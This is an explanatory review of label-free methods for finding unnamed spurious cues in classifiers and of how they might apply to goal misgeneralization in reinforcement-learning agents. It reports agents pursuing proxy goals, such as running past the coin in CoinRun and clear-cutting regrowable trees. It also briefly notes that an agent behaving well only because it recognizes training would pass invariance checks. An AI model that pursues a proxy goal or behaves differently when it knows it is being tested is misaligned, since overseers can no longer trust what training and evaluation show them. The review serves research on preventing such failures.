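# Finding unknown spurious cues without labels, and what it implies for preventing goal misgeneralization

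## How is a wrongly learned goal like a spurious cue?

A spurious cue is a feature of the data that predicts the right answer during training but stops predicting it when conditions change. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes, pick up such cues easily. If nearly every training photograph of a cow has grass in it, the classifier learns to treat grass as evidence of a cow and fails on a cow at the beach. Goal misgeneralization is a related failure in agents, which are systems that take a series of actions instead of giving a single answer. The agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal, which earned the same reward as the intended goal during training but differs from it elsewhere.

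Several research groups have built methods for finding spurious cues that nobody has identified in advance, and nearly all of this work concerns classifiers. Whether it could help with agents depends on how closely learning a wrong goal resembles relying on a spurious cue. The two failures are broadly similar but differ in some details that matter.

### Birds and backgrounds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, an image collection that has become a standard test case. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The classifier's task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds on land backgrounds, while the rest have the opposite background. The bird is the intended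 feature, the one the designers want the model to use, and the background is the spurious cue. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

The researchers then trained a model with empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary method, which makes the model's average error on the training data as small as possible. The model classified every training image correctly and had an average accuracy of 97.3% on new images. The researchers also sorted the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. An annotation that records this combination is called a group label. The model's worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%. Worst-group accuracy is the usual measure of how much a model depends on a cue.

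Minimizing average error does little to favor using the bird over the background. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on all the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training after a single pass through the data, the model performed very close to this rule, with accuracy of 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. Longer training reduced the error on the exceptions in the training set to zero, apparently in large part because the model memorized them, since it still failed on new ones.

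### What several environments can reveal

Somebody has to know what the cue is to write group labels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed using weaker information, namely where each example came from. They call the data collected under one set of conditions an environment. In their thought experiment, 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. Cows look the same in both countries. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but its strength varies, which shows that the link is spurious.

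Mixing the two collections destroys this evidence. The pooled data still show that grass and cows go together, but no longer show that the strength of the link depends on the country. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers often lose this kind of evidence by shuffling data before training. The makers of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, mixed the work of different writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other, which removed the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next.

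Invariant learning is the attempt to train a model that uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, state the condition in a form that comes to this:

E[y | features, environment 1] = E[y | features, environment 2]

Here y is the label and E[y | …] is its average value among examples with the given features. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, and that 80% of cows and 20% of camels are on grass in the first country, compared with 90% and 10% in the second. Then a picture with a green background shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. The two sides of the equation differ, so the background must be excluded. The animal's shape satisfies the equation, but so does a useless feature that has the same value for every picture,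 which is why invariant learning methods also require accurate predictions.

Ordinary training is so prone to learning the cue because the cue is often the better predictor within any one environment. Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example in which one quantity causes an outcome, and the outcome causes a second quantity. They create two environments by changing the amount of noise. A regression on the cause alone gives a coefficient of exactly 1 in both environments, while a regression on the effect alone gives roughly 0.95 in one and 0.98 in the other. When ordinary regression uses both quantities in the first environment, it puts ten times as much weight on the effect as on the cause. Its predictions are good until somebody intervenes on the effect, and then they can be wrong by any amount.

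*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that the method of Arjovsky and colleagues depends on the spurious correlations varying across the training environments while the intended relation stays the same. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that a common version of the method sometimes fails to find the truly invariant predictor even when the correlations vary and there are infinitely many environments. Creager and colleagues also cite a careful comparison across image tasks in which no invariant learning method consistently beat ordinary training.

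### An agent that runs past the coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a simulated or real world, receives a numerical reward, and changes its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and no other reward. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every level, even though the levels differ a great deal.

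Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This can be hard to see from scores alone. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with 100,000 training levels and found that the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The small difference may just reflect skill at staying alive rather than pursuit of the coin. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

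### Two definitions

Armstrong and colleagues also give the definition that most clearly shows the likeness to spurious cues. An agent undergoes goal misgeneralization if its policy approximately matches the best policy for both the intended reward and some other reward on the training levels, but matches the best policy for only the other reward on new levels. In CoinRun, running right is optimal for both rewards until the coin moves.

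This definition is often attributed to Langosco and colleagues, because Armstrong and colleagues build on their formalism. Langosco and colleagues instead require that reward in the new situation be low and that the agent's behaviour look goal-directed, meaning that the pursuit of some reward explains its path better than a fixed routine with no aim does. They tested this on a small grid by comparing the probability of each path under a mixture of possible goals with its probability under a mixture of aimless routines. A policy that headed for the goal's old position counted as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, compared with 0.0674 for one that had memorized a sequence of moves and got stuck. The test thus separates a wrong goal from incompetence. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls their definition "semi-formal" because it does not specify what counts as low reward.

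Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, drop the requirement of reinforcement learning. Their definition applies when a trained model could do the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal and not the intended one. They gave a language model ten worked examples of evaluating an algebraic expression, each with two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask for. Given "6 + 2", the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. Always asking a question first was consistent with all ten examples. A goal in this sense is a description of behaviour, and Shah and colleagues do not claim that the model contains an inner representation of it.

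### Matching the terms

| In a classifier (Waterbirds) | In an agent (CoinRun) |
|---|---|
| Label: waterbird or landbird | Reward: 10 for the coin |
| Intended feature: the bird | Intended goal: get the coin |
| Spurious cue: the background | Proxy goal: go right |
| Minority group: waterbirds on land, landbirds on water | Distinguishing case: a level with the coin somewhere else |
| Environment: images from one source, with its own mix of backgrounds | Training setting: levels generated under one rule for placing the coin |

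Parts of this correspondence are explicit in the literature. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to a supervised model's use of unreliable features. They also suggest, in a single sentence, that invariant learning across diverse training environments might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward, but they did not test this. Matching an environment in invariant learning to a training setting in reinforcement learning is an inference from that sentence. The term "training setting" avoids confusion, because reinforcement learning researchers already call the simulated world an environment.

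The parallel between minority groups and distinguishing cases is the best supported. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Training on such a level can never discourage optimal pursuit of the proxy. They prove that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough to do so either. If distinguishing levels make up 1% of training, a policy that fails on all of them loses at most 1% of the attainable reward, so a training process that stops within 1% of the optimum may settle on that policy. Similarly, relying on the background in Waterbirds lowers average accuracy by only five points, because few training examples break the rule.

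*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the groups that Sagawa and colleagues used for classifiers to an agent that answers factual questions with a search tool and mathematical questions by running code. During training, a formatting tag accompanied the factual questions. When the researchers added the tag to a mathematical question, the agent called the search tool, which was no use for the task. This shows that a spurious cue can control an agent's actions. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the cue is still a mark in the input that triggers one choice.

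### Where the comparison is loose

Unlike a model trained on a fixed set of photographs, an agent helps determine what data it sees, and Langosco and colleagues note that every update to the policy shifts the training distribution. Shah and colleagues give an example from a small world where an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few remain. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly everything, and its reward stayed near zero for a long period before it learned to chop sustainably. The agent's own competence, rather than a move to a new test world, created the situation in which chopping fast and chopping sustainably were no longer the same goal. In a variant where trees could not regrow once all were gone, the damage was permanent. A method that searches a fixed dataset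 for exceptions can therefore miss the informative ones, because they may not exist until the agent has brought them about.

Reward also gives less information than a label. Each photograph of a waterbird on land is labeled as a waterbird, but a CoinRun agent has to reach the coin to learn that it matters. If the agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level, it gets no reward and no indication of what it missed.

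A goal also differs from a single input feature because it guides many steps, across situations that may share few visible details. For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues contrast the shortcut reward functions of goal misgeneralization with shortcut policies. Different parts of one agent may even learn different goals, an ambiguity that the backgrounds in Waterbirds don't have. The CoinRun agent has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how promising each situation is. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The estimates were highest just before the wall, yet the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The part that chooses actions had learned something like "go right", while the part that estimates had learned something like "be at the wall".

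An agent's goal also depends on its earlier training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and features from the first stage still influenced choices after the second. When the two training objects shared a feature, reversing their order could change the result substantially. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite preference in an agent trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both experiments used toy mazes, and neither supports a general rule about colour and shape.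 Together they suggest that the goal an agent learns depends not only on correlations in the final training data, but also on what it learned earlier and on inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference among rules that fit the data equally well.

For prevention, the most important difference is that a proxy may be perfectly correlated with the intended goal throughout training. Waterbirds contains about 240 images that contradict the background rule, but none of the CoinRun training levels contradict "go right". An agent following the proxy makes no mistakes in those levels that an agent seeking the coin would avoid, so a method that studies mistakes has none that would reveal the proxy. Recording the source of each level would not help either, because reaching the right-hand end earns a reward of 10 in every training setting. The two sides of the invariance equation are therefore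 equal, and "go right" passes as an invariant feature. An agent that behaves well only because it recognizes that it is in training would pass too.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal is imperfectly correlated with the intended one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent for short episodes in a world with apples to collect, monsters to avoid, and shields that destroy monsters. Apples earned reward and shields never did. In longer episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training contained information that distinguished the two goals, but too little for the agent to learn the right one. Such cases are closer to Waterbirds, and methods borrowed from work on spurious cues have the best chance of working on them.

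A wrong goal can also do more harm than a wrong label. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that visited them in a wrong order, it kept following and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its input included the negative rewards it was receiving.

### Why it matters that nobody has named the cue

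Once a cue is known, removing it is mostly an engineering problem. Sagawa and colleagues could paste birds onto any background, so they balanced the backgrounds in their test images. They also used group labels during training to minimize the worst group's error instead of the average error. Combined with a strong penalty on large model weights, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%.

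The named cue need not match the true one exactly. In a collection of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the spurious cue was gender, the researchers withheld the gender labels and instead supplied "wearing lipstick" along with four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true cue and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty. A rough guess gave most of the benefit, though someone still had to make it.

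The equivalent for an agent is to vary whatever the proxy depends on. Training on levels with varied coin positions makes the CoinRun agent much more likely to pursue the coin, but the experimenters knew what to vary because they had fixed it on purpose. In a realistic system, any feature that happened not to change during training is a candidate, and Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone can anticipate them all. Their hypothetical example is an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. It learned to book restaurants, but the intended goal was to arrange meetings the way she prefers. No designer in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic among the conditions to vary. Seeing the failure also does not always reveal what the proxy is. Langosco and colleagues needed the experiment with the passable wall to decide whether their agent was moving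 right or moving to the wall.

Designers cannot balance an unidentified cue out of the data, because they don't know which examples to add or which groups to compare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't require designers to identify the proxy, but they assume that designers can train on levels that distinguish it from the intended goal once a search has found them, and that the reward on those levels is correct. Creager and colleagues, working with classifiers, try to infer the missing groups from the errors of a first model that already relies on the cue.

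## How can a model's own mistakes expose a cue nobody has named?

Suppose a classifier has learned to call any animal on grass a cow. Most of its mistakes will then be cows that are not on grass and other animals that are on grass. A researcher who never thought of grass can still use these mistakes to train a second model that doesn't follow the same rule. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, observes that ordinary training's tendency to learn spurious features can help researchers search for them.

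Four methods for training classifiers, published between 2020 and 2024, use the mistakes of a flawed first classifier, called the reference model. Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice give those mistakes extra weight when they train the final model. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) and Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM) use the mistakes to divide pooled data into environments, which another method can then compare.

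### The idea in numbers

In a common test, a model must tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), with each digit printed in one of two colours. In the training data that Creager and colleagues used, the colour matches the label for 85% of images on average. The shape of the digit, which is the intended feature, matches the label for only 75%, because a quarter of the labels were flipped at random.

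Take 10,000 such images, with the two classes equally common, and suppose that whether the colour matches the label has no bearing on whether the shape does. When colour and shape disagree, colour is right 17 times for every 9 times that shape is. A classifier that minimizes average error will therefore follow the colour every time. It gets 8,500 images right and 1,500 wrong:

| | Images | Colour matches label | Shape matches label |
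|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 8,500 | 8,500 (100%) | 6,375 (75%) |
| Reference model wrong | 1,500 | 0 (0%) | 1,125 (75%) |

The two rows can serve as two environments. The relation between colour and label reverses from one to the other, while the relation between shape and label stays the same. An invariant learner therefore drops colour and keeps shape, although nobody has identified colour as a problem or even as a feature of the images.

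The example works only if the reference model relies only on the spurious cue and its mistakes are no more common among images with misleading shapes than among the rest. Real data meet these conditions only roughly, and much of the work on the four methods is an attempt to get closer to them.

### Giving the mistakes more weight

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested when a correlation harms a network. They coloured digits so that colour and digit matched in 99% of training images, then tested on images where the two were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit reached 50.34% accuracy, compared with 96.41% for one trained on images without the correlation. A network trained to name the colour was almost unaffected, at 99.97% compared with 100%. They concluded that a cue misleads a network only if it is easier to learn than the intended feature.

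The network also learns the easy cue first. During training, its error on images that fitted the cue fell quickly to nearly zero. Its error on the exceptions rose at first, and began to fall only once the network had almost fully learned the other images.

Learning from Failure uses this difference in timing. It trains two networks side by side, one deliberately biased and one meant to be free of the bias. For the biased network, Nam and colleagues replaced the usual loss (the penalty that training reduces) with

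(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this one multiplies each example's influence on the network by p^q. Examples that the network already gets right therefore count for more and difficult ones for less, so the network commits itself further to whatever rule it found early.

The other network learns from the same examples, but each one has the weight

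biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + other network's loss)

If the biased network gives 95% probability to the class that the colour suggests, and the other network gives 70% to the labelled class, an image whose colour matches its label has a weight of about 0.13. Each of the rare exceptions has a weight of about 0.89, which is about seven times as much.

When 99.5% of the training digits fit the colour cue, this method raised accuracy on images without the correlation from 35.34% to 63.39%, compared with 59.67% for a method that had access to the colour labels. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses human knowledge, though of a generic kind that is easy to supply, because someone has to believe that the unwanted cue is easier to learn than the intended one.

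Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) simplified the procedure in *Just Train Twice*. They trained a reference model in the ordinary way but stopped early, and listed the training examples it got wrong. They then trained a new model on the same data, with each listed example repeated a fixed number of times.

In the worked example, repeating each mistake about 5.7 times would make colour right half the time, and so useless, while shape would still be right 75% of the time. Shape is the better predictor for any factor between roughly 1.9 and 17. Below that range, colour is still better. Above it, the model does best by predicting the opposite of what the colour suggests, so it still relies on colour. The method therefore needs a reasonable factor, which can't be worked out from the list of mistakes.

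Liu and colleagues tested Just Train Twice on four data sets that became the usual benchmarks: Waterbirds, the celebrity faces in CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The spurious cue is negation, because sentences that contradict others often contain words like "never". In CivilComments, the model sorts online comments into toxic and non-toxic, and the spurious cue is mentions of certain demographic groups, which are more common in toxic comments. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. On average across the four data sets, it closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and a method that had group labels for every training example.

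The lists of mistakes were much messier than the table above. On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training data. The list also contained many waterbirds on water, which fit the background rule. Liu and colleagues suspect that the reference model missed them because waterbirds of any kind are uncommon in the data. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the benefit came from correcting an imbalance between the classes, which has little to do with backgrounds.

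However, it hardly mattered which individual pictures were on the list. When Liu and colleagues swapped each one for a random picture from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Keeping the list fixed did matter. Replacing it every 10 training rounds with the final model's current mistakes lowered accuracy to 77.1%, because a model that is already losing its dependence on the cue makes less useful mistakes.

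### Splitting the data into environments

EIIL, a method by Creager and colleagues, uses the invariance condition to assign training examples to two environments. It first trains a reference model and freezes it. It then gives each example a probability of belonging to environment 1 rather than environment 2, and adjusts these probabilities to make the reference model violate the invariance condition as much as possible. Finally, it trains a new model from scratch on the two environments, using a method that needs environments as input.

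Arjovsky and colleagues had introduced a way to measure the violation, based on multiplying all of a model's outputs by a single number. If the model suits every environment equally well, moving that number slightly away from 1 won't lower the error in any of them. The slope of the error at 1 therefore shows how large the violation is. Invariant learning changes the model to make this slope small, whereas EIIL keeps the model fixed and changes the environments to make the slope large.

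Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious cue, one of the worst possible splits puts the examples where cue and label agree in one environment and those where they disagree in the other. These groups are the two rows of the table in the worked example. If red normally goes with high digits, every red image is labelled high in one environment and low in the other, so the average label among red images differs as much as possible between the two.

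Creager and colleagues acknowledge that other splits violate the condition equally badly. One puts all the high digits in one environment and all the low digits in the other. Even shape then relates differently to the label in each environment, so an invariant learner has no feature left to use. The proof shows that the useful split is among the best solutions to the search, but it does not guarantee that the search will find it.

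The search often worked well in practice. On the coloured digits, where colour matched the label for only 10% of test images, EIIL classified 68.4% of the images correctly, compared with 13.8% for ordinary training. Perfect use of shape alone would give 75%. Invariant learning with the environments supplied in the data set reached 65.5%, slightly less than EIIL. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one of those environments and 90% in the other, so the contrast is fairly weak. Splitting the data by the model's mistakes can create environments where these rates are close to 0% and 100%.

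On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues combined the inferred environments with Sagawa and colleagues' method for minimizing the worst group's error. Worst-group accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for ordinary training and 84.6% with true group labels. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 97.3% to 96.9%. Most of the exceptions were in the same environment, although the algorithm had no background labels. A partly trained reference model worked better than a fully trained one, probably because networks learn simple features such as background colour early.

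The gain on CivilComments was smaller, from 61.6% to 67.0%, while using true group labels gave 69.8%. CivilComments has 269,038 training comments, and adjusting a separate probability for each was too slow. Creager and colleagues instead used a shortcut, which in this case just separated the comments the reference model got wrong from those it got right.

### When the reference model learns the intended feature

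The same method can also discard the feature we want to keep. Suppose that only 5% of the coloured digits had flipped labels. Shape would then match the label for 95% of images and colour for 85%, as before. Ordinary training would now favour shape, and the reference model would get 500 of the 10,000 images wrong. Shape would match the label for none of those 500 images and all of the others. Colour would match it for 85% of the images in both groups, so an invariant learner would keep colour and discard shape.

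Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in this experiment. With more than 20% flipped, EIIL matched or beat invariant learning with the supplied environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than that method but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, ordinary training did well and EIIL failed.

When a hand-written rule that used only colour replaced the reference model, EIIL did well at every level of label noise, so the later steps had been working. They remove whatever the reference model relied on, whether or not it should be removed.

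The reference model does not have to fail completely. On Waterbirds, ordinary training learns something about both birds and backgrounds, and EIIL still helped. But a designer who does not know the cue will not know which of these cases applies. Creager and colleagues suggest choosing a reference model that does much worse on validation data (examples kept out of training) that contain the kind of change expected in use. That would help, but someone has to know what change to expect and collect examples of it.

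### Labels hidden in the validation data

Each of these methods has settings to choose, such as when to stop training the reference model and how much weight to put on its mistakes. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one that scores best on the validation data. If the score is worst-group accuracy, someone who knew the cue has labelled the groups in those data.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged this and measured its effect. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure fell further, from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA. Choosing by average accuracy favours long training and weak penalties on large weights, which make it easier for the model to memorize the exceptions.

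Just Train Twice can work with few labels. It still scored 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, though its score fell to 76.0% with half as many. This avoids labelling thousands of training images when the cue is known, but it doesn't help with an unknown cue, because the difficulty is knowing what to label.

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, argued that this dependence defeats the purpose of the whole approach. They compared methods by average worst-group accuracy over the same four benchmarks, with and without group labels in the validation data:

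| Method | Group labels in validation data | No group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.9% | 63.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 68.9% | 56.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 76.2% | 58.9% |
| XRM | not needed | 80.4% |

Without the labels, both older reweighting methods did worse than ordinary training. EIIL has no complete average in the comparison, but it dropped from 78.7% to 64.5% on Waterbirds and from 77.8% to 41.7% on CelebA.

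### Two networks that repeat each other's mistakes

XRM, Pezeshki and colleagues' own method, is meant to work without those labels. It first splits the training data randomly into two halves and trains one network on each, so every training example is new to one of the two networks. A network can get an exception right by memorizing it, so a mistake on an example it has never trained on is better evidence of the rule it follows.

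Ordinary training would still leave the networks too accurate on the exceptions to separate them from the other examples. On Waterbirds, each network would classify roughly half of the rarest group correctly, so the exceptions would be split between the two environments. XRM makes the networks less accurate on the exceptions by changing labels during training. When the network that has not trained on an example confidently gives the wrong answer, that answer may replace the label the other network learns from. With two classes, the probability of replacement is 2p − 1, where p is the network's confidence in the wrong answer. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time, and one given with 50% confidence never does.

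Suppose a low digit in the coloured-digits data has the colour usual for high digits. The network that hasn't trained on this image predicts "high" because of the colour, and that prediction becomes the image's label for training the other network. This removes an exception to the colour rule from the training data, so the second network follows colour more closely and makes more mistakes of the same kind, which the first network then learns from. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". By the end, the altered labels ideally record the colour instead of the class.

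XRM then compares both networks' answers with the original labels. Any example that either network gets wrong goes into one environment, and the rest go into the other. The same rule works on validation examples, so the inferred environments can replace the human group labels that older methods needed for choosing settings. To choose the two networks' own settings, XRM counts how many labels have changed by the end of training and picks the settings with the highest count. On Waterbirds, this count correlated closely with the final model's worst-group accuracy.

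Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training reached the 80.4% in the table with XRM's environments, 80.6% with human annotations, and 67.3% with only class labels. XRM also took only 10 minutes to run on Waterbirds, whereas one competing method that searches for difficult splits took 20 hours on the same hardware.

These results answer the objection about validation labels on the standard benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence that inferred environments can generally replace human ones. When Pezeshki and colleagues used a simpler final step, which discards data until all groups are the same size, XRM's environments gave 44.6% on CivilComments, compared with 71.1% for human labels. On MultiNLI, XRM did better, with 72.0% compared with 52.4%. Another method, bias amplification (BAM), also did well without group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues' table lists it at 79.8%, 0.6 points behind XRM,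 although they describe Just Train Twice as second best in that setting.

The most direct evidence that XRM can find a cue nobody has named comes from CIFAR-10, a general collection of small images without group labels. XRM only sorted the images by whether its networks classified them correctly. Pezeshki and colleagues then looked at the planes and deer to work out what distinguished the two groups. The correctly classified images were typical, with planes in blue skies and deer in green landscapes, while the misclassified ones were less typical. They concluded that background colour was a spurious cue for both classes.

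Like Learning from Failure, XRM assumes that the feature a network learns fastest is the unwanted one. XRM did worse than ordinary training when the intended feature was simpler than the unwanted one, and a designer may have no way to tell from pooled data which of the two is simpler.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods still use reference models, but for more than listing the models' mistakes. In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) train a model that estimates its uncertainty about each answer. They then retrain only its last layer on held-out examples, drawn equally from each class. Examples the model had classified correctly get a weight of 1, and each misclassified example gets a weight equal to the model's uncertainty about it.

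In Ye and colleagues' formula, the uncertainty can never exceed 1, so a mistake counts at most as much as a correct answer, and confident mistakes count for less. The method therefore differs more from Just Train Twice than they suggest when they describe it as giving more weight to mistakes. Some of its success may come from the balanced classes and the fresh data. In their tests on CelebA, balancing the classes helped.

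They choose settings by the model's accuracy on its worst class, which requires only ordinary class labels. Worst-group accuracy was 92.2% on Waterbirds, 84.4% on CelebA, 74.5% on MultiNLI and 80.2% on CivilComments. These figures are higher than XRM's published results on every dataset except CelebA, where XRM reached 89.1%, but the two methods weren't run under the same conditions.

Ye and colleagues also tested their method on chest X-rays, with groups defined by patients' race and gender. This is closer to a practical application than birds pasted onto backgrounds. Compared with ordinary training, their method raised accuracy on the worst group from 22.0% to 73.6% but lowered average accuracy from 90.8% to 79.9%.

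Comparisons in this literature need some care. Ye and colleagues list Learning from Failure among the methods that use no group labels, but the Waterbirds and CelebA scores they report for it come from Liu and colleagues, who tuned it on group labels.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested the methods under harder conditions, using small training and validation sets and an extremely strong spurious correlation that also held in the validation data. Earlier evaluations, including those of Sagawa and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, had often used validation data with many exceptions to the correlation. In Delzer and Bender's view, this made tuning unrealistically easy and made the methods look more robust than they were.

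They found that having too few exceptions made the choice of models and settings unreliable. For example, if 1% of a 500-image validation set are exceptions, there are only five, and one more mistake lowers the measured accuracy on that group by 20 points.

Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain group labels automatically with Spectral Relevance Analysis. This tool maps the areas of each image that influenced the model's decision, then sorts similar maps into clusters, in the hope that each cluster corresponds to one way of deciding. It had trouble with complex features and with very small groups, so a designer who has few exceptions to check a method against cannot rely on it to find them.

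The study did not include Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice, EIIL or XRM, so its results apply to them only indirectly. XRM is the most vulnerable of the four, because it relies on inferred labels in the validation data to choose the final model. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation worked most consistently in Delzer and Bender's tests. It needs no group labels, but it needs a teacher. The method alters an image until the model changes its answer, and the teacher judges whether the object in the image has really changed. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, although an unbiased model can be used in experiments.

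### Several cues at once

Real data can contain more than one spurious cue. Suppose each of the 10,000 digits also has a border that matches the label for 80% of images, independently of colour and shape. If the reference model still uses only colour, its mistakes and correct answers form the same two environments as before, and the comparison rules out colour. But the border matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, so it passes as an invariant feature along with shape. Because the border predicts the label better than shape does, the final model will rely on it more.

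The split removes the cue that the reference model used but leaves in place any cue unrelated to it. A cue that tends to mislead on the same images as colour would change between the environments and be easier to catch. One could repeat the process with the final model as the next reference model, which would expose the border. But colour is unrelated to the border, so it would now pass the comparison, and since it matches the label more often than shape does, the next model would go back to using colour. To remove both cues, a designer would have to keep the first split and accept only features that pass both comparisons, which would leave shape. Another round would expose shape as well, and the procedure has no rule for when to stop.

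Most of the standard benchmarks do not test whether a list of mistakes can separate several cues, because they define their groups by a single cue. CivilComments comes closest, with 16 overlapping groups based on two classes and mentions of eight demographic identities. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy there from 57.4% to 69.3%, about the same as the 69.9% from worst-group training with labels. But those labels recorded only whether a comment mentioned any of the identities, and Liu and colleagues note that balancing the toxic and non-toxic classes did about as well. The result is therefore weak evidence that mistakes can separate several cues.

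Delzer and Bender also considered one cue at a time. They point out that additional cues divide the data into more, smaller groups, which worsens the shortage of exceptions. With two classes and ten independent two-valued cues, there are 2,048 groups, and even a large data set may have no examples of many of them.

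## Can training data alone show which cue was intended?

More data would ease the shortage of exceptions that Delzer and Bender describe, but it would not show a designer which cue to remove. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved that the intended feature is not, in general, identifiable from pooled data, however many examples they contain, because a rival explanation fits the data equally well.

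### Two histories for the same digits

In the earlier example of 10,000 coloured digits, colour matches the label for 85% of images and shape for 75%. So far, shape has been the intended feature and colour the spurious cue. Lin and colleagues describe another way to produce the same images, in which colour is the intended feature and shape is the spurious cue.

If shape is intended, the label follows the shape of the digit, except that a random quarter of the labels are wrong. The colour then follows the label, for 80% of images in one environment and 90% in the other. If colour is intended, the label follows the colour with 15% of labels wrong, and the shape follows the label for 80% of images in one environment and 70% in the other. With 5,000 images from each environment, the counts are:

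| What matches the label | Shape intended, environment 1 | Shape intended, environment 2 | Colour intended, environment 1 | Colour intended, environment 2 | Pooled total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shape and colour | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 | 6,375 |
| Shape only | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 | 1,125 |
| Colour only | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 | 2,125 |
| Neither | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 | 375 |

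The top row gives the probability that both features match the label. If shape is intended, this is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 in the first environment and 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 in the second. If colour is intended, it is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 in the first and 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595 in the second. Both pairs average 0.6375. The same calculation gives 0.1125, 0.2125 and 0.0375 for the other three rows.

A record of which environment each image came from would reveal the intended cue, because that cue matches the label equally often in both environments. If shape is intended, shape matches the label for 3,750 images in each environment, while colour matches for 4,000 in one and 4,500 in the other. If colour is intended, colour matches for 4,250 in each, while shape matches for 4,000 in one and 3,500 in the other. Pooling the environments leaves only the last column of the table, which is the same in both cases.

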